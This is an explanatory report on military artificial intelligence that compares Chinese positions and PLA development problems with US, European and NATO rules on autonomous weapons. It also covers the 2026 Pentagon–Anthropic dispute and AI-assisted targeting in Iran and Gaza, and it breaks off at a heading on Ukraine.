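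Chinese researchers worried a great deal about data. Those at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them, so other units could not train software on them. Others wrote that, with no recent war to draw on, the PLA took some of its data from exercises that lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. A model trained on exercises to recognise an enemy may instead learn the habits of the Chinese soldiers playing that enemy. Even a real battle might not solve the problem, because somebody has to label the data afterwards, and it is often unclear whether a vehicle was a decoy or what destroyed it.

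Sensors and communications were also a concern. The vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association judged domestic sensors much worse than the best foreign ones, and other authors considered underwater sensors inadequate. Drones produced more video than their data links could carry, and jamming could cut those links. Many authors also thought AI was too hard to explain or control. They feared that it would mistake civilians or friendly troops for targets or escalate a crisis, and that soldiers would not use a system they did not trust.

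Some of the most practical complaints were about standards and testing. If two factories store drone video in different formats, engineers have to convert it before they can train one model on both collections. One article described development under "scattered and chaotic conditions". Authors also wrote that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Ten conditions, such as weather, terrain and jamming, with five possible values each, make nearly 10 million combinations. At 100 trials a day, a team would need more than 260 years to cover them. Designers of a swarm have to test each drone and then the whole group, because some faults appear only when the drones interact.

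Bresnick cautions that these articles are incomplete evidence, since many authors had no access to secret programmes, those who did could not write about them, and censorship may have removed some criticism. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but researchers may also call for better sensors because they want funding to develop them.

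Newer Chinese sources, though different in kind, suggest that the data problem remains. Lim counted 77 articles in the *PLA Daily* in 2025 that linked AI to data quality or related subjects, up from nine in 2018, and another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets, or that a model might score highly in evaluation but do poorly in practice. Yi, the Tsinghua researcher, told Military Times in 2026 that the PLA lacked the volume of operational data American forces had accumulated over decades. The increase in articles may mean that officers are working harder on the problem, not that it is getting worse.

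Engineers can manage with less military data by training a model on millions of civilian pictures and then adjusting it with a few hundred military ones, or by generating artificial examples in a simulator. The 2024 study recommended both approaches, along with help from commercial data companies. China also has a large stock of surveillance data, which Stokes expects to help the PLA with image recognition. He urged American intelligence agencies to find out whether Russia was sharing data from its wars in Ukraine and Syria. Such data would show the PLA how drones and jamming behave in a real war, but would contain few examples of what the PLA would most need to recognise near Taiwan, such as American submarines and carrier aircraft.

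### Politically unacceptable answers

The Chinese government also worries about what a model might produce. Bresnick told Military Times that officials were afraid of data at odds with Xi or the Party's ideals, and did not want to lose control of it.

Developers of public chatbots deal with this by training their models to avoid sensitive subjects or repeat official positions, as Chinese rules require. Those rules do not apply to software the PLA runs only for itself, but a unit that downloads a public model gets one that has already been trained this way. An officer planning a landing might ask how people in Taiwan would react. A model that repeated Beijing's position that only a small minority of separatists oppose unification would be politically safe but could badly mislead the officer.

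Engineers can retrain a downloaded model to answer more frankly, but someone would then have to approve a system that contradicts the Party about Taiwan, at a time when generals are losing their posts for disloyalty. No PLA project is publicly known to have failed for this reason. The risk mainly applies to language models that give advice or forecast events, since a model that tracks ships would rarely produce a political statement.

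The PLA's command system could also limit how much AI speeds up decisions. Suppose the "digital chief of staff" cuts a battalion's ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes. If the battalion then has to wait 30 minutes for approval from a higher headquarters, the total falls only from 40 minutes to 35.7, or about 11 per cent. The PLA would get the full benefit only if the higher headquarters let the battalion act without asking. The *PLA Daily* insists that human commanders keep the final decision, but that leaves open how junior they may be.

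Xi could instead use AI to centralise command further. Software that combines the video from every drone might let a theatre headquarters command a battalion directly. This would suit the Party and might work well until an enemy jammed the communication links. A battalion used to instructions from above would then have to make its own decisions with little practice. Under the PLA's own theory of systems destruction warfare, both sides would attempt such jamming.

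### Which obstacles come from central direction?

Bresnick found that American forces also struggle with untrustworthy AI, poorly organised data and vulnerable networks, so China would probably have these problems under any political system. Its shortage of combat data comes from 47 years without a war rather than from central direction.

The centre is much more directly responsible for officers' fear of reporting bad news. Officers in every army exaggerate, but in the PLA the person who could reassure them is the one conducting the purges, and no independent legislature or press can check their reports. The Party also chose to impose political limits on what a model may produce.

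Corruption has mixed causes. Liao and Arostegui blame the Party's controlling approach for much of the inefficiency it wants to remove, because the state companies it protects face little competition and no outside body can audit them. They also suggest some duplication may be deliberate, since spare organisations under Party control can speed up coordination in a crisis. A central leadership can also correct some of its own mistakes quickly, as it tried to do with the 2019 pricing rules.

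Even the chip controls are partly a response to Chinese policy. Washington imposed them to keep advanced chips from helping the PLA, and military-civil fusion makes it hard for American officials to trust that a chip sold to a Chinese company will stay in civilian use. The policy gives the PLA easier access to China's private AI industry, but it has therefore also helped to limit the hardware that industry can buy.

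## What limits does China accept on autonomous weapons?

China has told other governments that it would ban one kind of autonomous weapon and keep the rest under human control. It defines the banned kind so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing a military would want to build. The promise of human control covers far more weapons, but China has not published what that promise requires of PLA units.

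China has made most of these statements in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Chinese diplomats write them for foreign governments. The statements do not bind the PLA, but they are the closest thing China has to a public policy on the subject.

### Five traits and one drone

China gave its fullest definition in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it says states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It defines an unacceptable weapon by five traits.

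The earlier example of a drone that attacks radar trucks without asking permission while a soldier stays "on the loop" shows how much that excludes. Suppose the drone is a loitering drone, which circles an area until it finds a target, and the soldier can call it back by radio.

| Trait | China's meaning | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or another means, to kill | Yes |
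| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, a soldier supervises it |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, the soldier can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only what it identifies as a radar truck |
| Evolution | It learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, engineers fix its software before take-off |

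The drone has one of the five traits. China would probably classify it as acceptable, since that category includes weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" if they comply with the laws of war, stay under human control and "can be suspended by human beings at any time".

If engineers removed the drone's radio receiver, it would have three of the five traits: it would be lethal, it would act alone after launch, and nobody could stop it. The proposed ban still would not apply, because China wrote it for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". But the drone would not be acceptable either, since nobody could suspend it. It would fit neither of China's two categories, and an enemy could put the original drone in the same position by jamming its radio. Read literally, the requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" would exclude most drones that choose their own targets, because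 any radio link can fail. It is unclear whether China means it literally.

The last two traits narrow the ban most. A commander has little use for a weapon that attacks regardless of the target, since it might attack his own troops, or for one that develops abilities he did not expect. Even an anti-personnel landmine has only four of the five traits. It kills, works without a human once buried, cannot be called off and does not distinguish a soldier from a child, but it does not learn. China also wrote that the traits "should include but not limited to" these five, which would allow it to add a sixth and narrow the ban further.

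The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, treats the five traits as a single set and contrasts them with other states' proposals to outlaw weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Those proposals might cover the drone without a receiver. The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. That rule would ban a drone that targeted soldiers even if its recall button worked.

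Chinese delegates reject the charge that their definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they argued that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. That is a fair reason to write a rule early, but it does not explain why the rule should cover only weapons that also learn and kill indiscriminately.

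The 2022 definition also leaves out most of the PLA's publicly known projects. China wanted the talks to focus on platforms that carry a lethal payload, and argued that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern if it plays no part in the killing, as with reconnaissance drones. This position would exclude the 200 drones that state television showed one soldier supervising. It would also exclude the "digital chief of staff" and the air force's strike planner, which advise people and carry no weapons.

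### What a ban would leave states free to test

China's support for a treaty has varied. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. In its April 2018 paper, which contained the five traits, China dropped that support and called only for "full consideration" of whether existing law applied. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the PLA writing in Lawfare, interpreted the change as strategic ambiguity and a preference for keeping options open.

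On 13 April, days after submitting the 2018 paper, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban after all. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only". On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent, since a ban on use alone would let a country develop, test and stockpile the weapon.

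In 2022 China again suggested a legal instrument and again cited the blinding laser protocol as a model. That protocol prohibits states from using or transferring such lasers, but not from developing or producing them. A treaty copied from it would not limit testing, even of a weapon with all five traits.

China has come closest to proposing limits on testing in its broader position on military AI. China (2021) called on countries to show "self-restraint" in AI research and development, avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may cause serious consequences, train operators, and hold people responsible for what their systems do. It also asked them to restrict the military use of AI data, although its own latest five-year plan promises to develop its military's data resources.

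These are instructions to countries in general, with no thresholds or inspections. A state could satisfy "self-restraint" by cancelling a project or delaying it for a month. In 2022 China added that each country should decide its own measures according to its national situation, so two countries could run very different trials and both claim to comply.

China's latest arms control white paper, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in English, dates from November 2025. Its section on military AI is shorter and more general. It calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It does not mention the five traits or define control, so the term could cover both a soldier who approves each attack and one who only switches the drone on.

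China also denies in the white paper that it takes part in any AI arms race, and describes its programme as a response to global military trends and the needs of national defence. Other governments describe their programmes in much the same way, so the denial is not much of a constraint.

### Votes, summits and Geneva

China has been cautious when other governments have tried to move faster. It abstained on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and again on the 2024 resolution. Chinese diplomats have said they would support a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe". The white paper uses the same phrase in its passage on nuclear weapons, where China promises to join multilateral disarmament talks at that point. China has long expected the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first, and for decades it has not considered the conditions met.

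China's record at the summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, is similar. It endorsed the first summit's call to action, which was general and not binding. It did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

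In its *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting, China called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons. It hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible" but did not propose a treaty. The forum matters because the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. At the General Assembly, a large majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a few military powers, although the resolution does not bind them.

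At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the Red Cross reminding governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts has two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

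China was not among the seven, but the published accounts do not blame it for the result. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes *Guardian* reporting, lists China with Iran and the European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The summary also lists Britain, France, Germany and Japan among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement.

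China therefore looked more open to a treaty in Geneva than several Western governments did. This counts modestly in its favour, because China could support having a protocol without agreeing with others on its contents, and a protocol built on the five traits would require China to give up nothing. Because Russia objected, no other delegation had to show how strict a text it would accept. The experts' talks should reveal more, because China will have to say whether it still wants all five traits.

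### Nuclear launches and the Shenzhen talks

China's clearest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use them. Both governments included the point in their published accounts. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and neither side offered a way to verify it.

The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose that software monitoring satellite data mistakes a rocket launch for an attack, and a leader with ten minutes to respond orders a nuclear strike. Both countries would still have kept to the understanding because a human made the decision, even though it was based on the software's error.

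Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* reviews Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons and finds analysts worried that AI will shorten the time for decisions, reach wrong conclusions from poor data, and give hackers a way in. Nobody can fully see how such a system reasons, so each side would also struggle to predict what the other's system might do in a crisis.

Chinese analysts also fear that AI will help US forces find China's land-based and submarine-based nuclear weapons, which could deprive China of its second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, so it has more to fear from software that finds launchers. The Lima understanding did not restrict such software.

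Xi discussed the subject again with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His description of the agreement's scope changed as he spoke. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to not launching a "major military operation" without a human involved.

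The first of these promises would require a person to be involved in every drone attack, while the last would allow a general to order a landing on Taiwan and then leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" but did not mention weapons. The evidence for the agreement is therefore an American official's description. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations.

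### What the PLA tells its own soldiers

The PLA also promises human control in Chinese-language writing aimed mainly at domestic readers. In 2018, Lim counted 45 *PLA Daily* articles that left the final decision to a human commander, compared with 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the newspaper's articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513.

The reassurance therefore grew somewhat faster than the coverage, appearing in about 4.7 per cent of the AI articles in 2018 and about 6.1 per cent in 2025. But articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the 3.4-fold rise in the reassurance is close to what would be expected if the newspaper had kept repeating it at the same rate in those articles.

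Lim searched the full text of articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for Chinese terms about AI, command and Party control. He then identified themes from combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, rather than sorting the articles by hand or with an automated classifier. An article counted if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides". This method is consistent from year to year, which suits a study of trends, but it counts a long feature containing one stock phrase the same as an essay devoted to the subject.

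Because the newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, Lim treats the counts as evidence of institutional commitment, not sincerity. The counts also do not show what units do. The newspaper could keep printing that commanders decide even if an air defence brigade set its software to fire automatically at incoming drones.

The brigade's commander might not see a contradiction. Articles in *PLA Daily* describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy to a machine and keep the power to intervene, so "final authority" does not have to mean approving each shot. The usual argument in the newspaper is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. An officer who switched on the automatic mode would still be responsible for the results.

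The line does have some practical value. An officer who objected to an automatic weapon could quote it to his superiors, and if the newspaper stopped printing it, that would be an early sign of a change in policy.

### Rules inside the PLA

The PLA has no publicly known rule on which AI weapons a unit may test, who must approve the trial or when a person must authorise an attack. China has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons. The white paper doesn't mention one, though it would have been an obvious place to do so. It says China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism", which leaves it unclear whether either exists.

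Some binding rules apply to all weapons, including those that use AI. China is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so Article 36 requires it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. China has not published how it carries out these reviews, so outsiders do not know whether it has ever rejected or changed an AI system because of one.

The Central Military Commission also issued regulations on testing and evaluating military equipment, which took effect in February 2022. They set out performance trials, then operational trials, then assessment in service. The authorities released a summary but not the text, so the public cannot tell whether software that learns has to pass extra tests. It may need them because, unlike a fixed program, it can be retrained after its trials and then behave differently.

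The absence of stricter published rules is weak evidence that none exist, since the PLA keeps many of its regulations internal. Its drone units presumably have orders about when they may fire, as any army's would. The unpublished rules could be tighter than the Pentagon's or much looser. Because these rules are secret, they can't reassure foreign governments.

### Caution or diplomacy

One reading of this record is that Chinese leaders are sincerely cautious because the Party's power depends on an army that acts only on its orders, and a weapon that chooses its own targets might act without them. The white paper's reason for human control, preventing "unauthorized actions", fits this concern better than a concern for civilians. The *PLA Daily*'s insistence that authority stays with commanders, even as its coverage of AI has more than doubled, also fits this concern better. Chinese analysts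 who worry about nuclear accidents have good reasons too, since China would suffer from such an accident as much as anyone.

The other reading is that China uses the talks to restrain its rivals while it builds the weapons it wants. Its definition rules out very little, and its proposals would not restrict development or testing. It has also used its papers on military AI to complain about "man-made barriers" in technology, which in practice means American export controls, and to urge major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". A country behind the United States in military AI would gain from looser export controls and from American restraint.

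These motives can coexist, and they are hard to tell apart because almost nothing China has accepted would require it to give anything up. China would give better evidence of its motives by accepting a restriction that made the PLA give something up, for example by publishing a rule that stopped a project or by supporting a ban in Geneva on weapons with only two or three of the five traits.

Party control also explains some limits better than others. It gives Xi a strong reason to insist that people decide whether to start a war, launch a nuclear weapon or attack a foreign ship. It gives him much less reason to care whether a soldier or a program picks out a radar truck in a battle he has already ordered. It might even make the program more attractive, since software can't be bribed or join a faction. China's commitments roughly follow this pattern, and are firmest on nuclear launches and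 vaguest on the small drones that the PLA is most likely to use in large numbers.

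## What do Western militaries treat as too risky?

The claim that Beijing tests systems Western militaries consider too risky implies that those militaries have set a limit on acceptable risk. The most detailed published rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires senior officials to approve many of them before the military develops or fields them.

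### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a 2012 text, classifies a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, because the operator can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

The drone that hunts for a radar truck is therefore semi-autonomous only if a soldier approves the attack. Software may still find the truck and steer the drone into it. The soldier cannot give this approval by telling the drone in advance to hit any truck of a certain model, because a type of target does not count as a selected target. He has to pick particular trucks or a particular convoy.

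An autonomous drone of this kind needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior US officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three can stop the weapon at either stage by refusing.

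In the first review, officials check the drone's design and test plans. The drone must allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the commander gave it an hour and a ten-kilometre square, it must break off or ask for instructions when the hour ends. The officials also consider the risk to bystanders and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second review, they look at test results, including how the drone performed against an enemy's likely countermeasures and whether engineers can quickly correct unexpected behaviour. If engineers later retrain the drone to attack fuel lorries as well, it will probably need both approvals again.

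Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The table applies the rules to some examples.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a truck the soldier approved | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
| The same gun, set to pick out and fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
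| Jammer that chooses which enemy radios to disrupt | No | Non-lethal, and aimed at equipment |
| Drone that attacks radar trucks unless someone stops it | Yes | Autonomous and offensive |
| Sea mine | No | Outside the directive |
| Software that drafts target lists for a headquarters | Usually no | Not itself a weapon system |

The exemption for defensive guns and missiles exists because a crew may have only seconds to react. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Hicks, who signed the 2023 text, cited the Aegis system on American destroyers and the Phalanx gun as examples of autonomy the military had used for decades. Such systems still carry risk. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

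An American laboratory could try out an early version of the drone on a test range before seeking the three officials' approval. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The general requirements for safe design and realistic trials still apply to a prototype.

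The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the 2026 defence act, and LawAI, a legal research group, lists it among the act's notable parts.

### Why it is not a ban

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not forbid any weapon just because it is autonomous. Before the directive was revised in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revision did not require a human in the loop either.

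NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the directive became the centre of an argument in Washington about whether the guardrails are adequate. The Pentagon has responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe current practice, but officials could change the practice without breaking the directive.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in both versions. The vagueness has a practical reason, since a sailor facing a missile has far less time to judge than a pilot looking for a truck. But it also makes the standard hard to fail, because two officials could disagree about whether switching on the same drone over a chosen area was enough judgement.

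The American review procedure is public, but the Pentagon said little when DefenseScoop asked in 2023 which weapons it had reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the officials have applied the standard or whether any weapon has ever failed the review.

### Did the rule change in 2026?

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

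The memorandum leaves unclear what the new text will contain. Trump wanted to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also wanted AI that is reliable, controllable and thoroughly tested. He justified the hurry partly by claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he named no country and gave no example.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

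According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate committee's version has more detailed rules, but its path through Congress is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

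CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for a wider definition, under which the Pentagon should regulate software as a weapon if it combines the sensor data, picks the targets and decides when to strike, because that software matters more than the drone that carries the explosive. The counterargument is that almost every modern headquarters uses software for some of these tasks, so a broad definition could require three senior officials to approve a map program.

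### Britain, France and NATO

European governments use stronger language about human control, but they also keep some flexibility. British policy has required "appropriate human oversight" since November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. Britain has also repeatedly denied having fully autonomous weapons or intending to develop them. But in its 2022 defence AI policy, it warned that real-time supervision could be an inappropriate constraint in some cases, such as when a warship is defending itself against hypersonic missiles.

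France comes closest to refusing fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, ruled out letting a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. Two years later her ministry's ethics committee advised rejecting "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and accepting "partially" autonomous ones under conditions. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules for attacking targets beyond the limits its commanders set. A radar-hunting drone with fixed software and a set search area would probably be permitted.

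NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO has no panel that approves its members' weapons, so each government interprets the principles for itself.

### Speed against risk

In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders became much more open about accepting risk. On 9 January Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to make the armed forces "AI-first". In it he told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers or users intend. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules not required by law. Directive 3000.09 is such a rule, but its text allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews.

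Much of the strategy concerned data, office software and intelligence. One of its leading projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth did not order anyone to skip the reviews of autonomous weapons, but he told the reviewers which kind of mistake he considers worse.

He applied the same reasoning to defences against drones in September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using a system. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. This policy is easier to defend than a general preference for speed, because a base without a working defence may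 lose people to the next attack. The memo did not change the rules for using the systems.

In April, the Joint Staff also approved a new version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces choose what to strike, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage about a future shift from humans starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for the drone, humans would move from in the loop to on the loop. The drafters also suggest that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require" completely autonomous systems, and they acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas. The chapter is about the future of targeting, so it is evidence of what planners expect and does not order forces to make the change.

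At UN talks in early September, the American and Russian delegations had two requirements deleted from a draft text, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. One required a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, and the other required the AI systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably". The United States could still impose these conditions on itself, and its own directive partly overlaps with them.

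KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. But four officials admitted that their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

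The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will add to the pressure for speed. Vincent quotes its approved mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. National Law Review reports that the Army has already told its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and equipment for breaching obstacles, with fielding by the 2028 financial year. The command would still be subject to Directive 3000.09, which bars combatant commanders from using a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, but it would be a powerful applicant for such approvals.

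### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, disagreed over how the military could use AI. Hegseth's January strategy required contracts with AI companies to allow any lawful use. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used on classified networks, agreed to adapt its terms. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

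Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models, the most capable ones, were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Officials could reasonably worry that a supplier might withhold or switch off a model during a campaign, and Trump's June memorandum ordered agencies to make sure that no company can do so.

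Both positions depended on how much one trusted the existing rules. If Directive 3000.09 already keeps unreliable models out of weapons, the Pentagon loses nothing by accepting Anthropic's limit, but the limit also adds little protection. If the Pentagon can revise the directive whenever it likes, a contractual limit adds more. At the time, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about what it would be allowed to do in the future.

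The Pentagon then classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the classification in court. By October it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

OpenAI accepted a contract with the Pentagon and published limits that look similar. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's July principles rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". However, the contract wording that OpenAI released in February barred the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the limit changes whenever the policy does. If the July principles reflect a later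 and firmer contract, the Pentagon has since accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it refused from Anthropic.

### An AI pilot against a crewed jet

Some Western tests have deliberately put people at risk, with precautions. In September 2023 an AI program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the tests the following April. The jets came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of roughly 1,900 kilometres an hour.

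The AI flew the X-62A and chose its manoeuvres. Safety pilots on board could switch the program off, but DARPA reported that they did not have to do so during the dogfights. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 earlier flights, which started with defensive manoeuvres. The Air Force did not reveal who won.

The test showed a willingness to let a learning program fly a full-sized aircraft near another crew, a risk that simulations don't carry. It did not involve live weapons or a decision to kill anyone. Because Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, the flights probably needed no senior review under it.

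### Iran and Gaza

American forces used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. They used Anthropic's model to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom in *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, insisted in March that people made the final decisions about what to strike. Anthropic's two limits did not rule out this use, because the model proposed targets but did not release weapons.

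The pace makes the quality of human checking important. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target, and five teams about seven. The military has not published how many people checked the targets or how often they rejected a suggestion. The Pentagon opened an investigation after one strike hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. It is not publicly known whether AI had any part in choosing that target.

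In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published a disturbing account of nominal human control in Israel's war in Gaza. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, it reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the full list would have been wrongly marked. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

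If the officers' account is right, a person stayed in the loop by approving every attack, but the approval hardly worked as a check. Directive 3000.09 also would not require a senior review of Lavender, because the directive regulates weapons and Lavender only produced names.

Israel has also fielded a true autonomous weapon. The Harpy, a loitering drone from the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source without human approval. People decide where and when to launch it. China was among its buyers.

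### Ukraine's last few hundred metres

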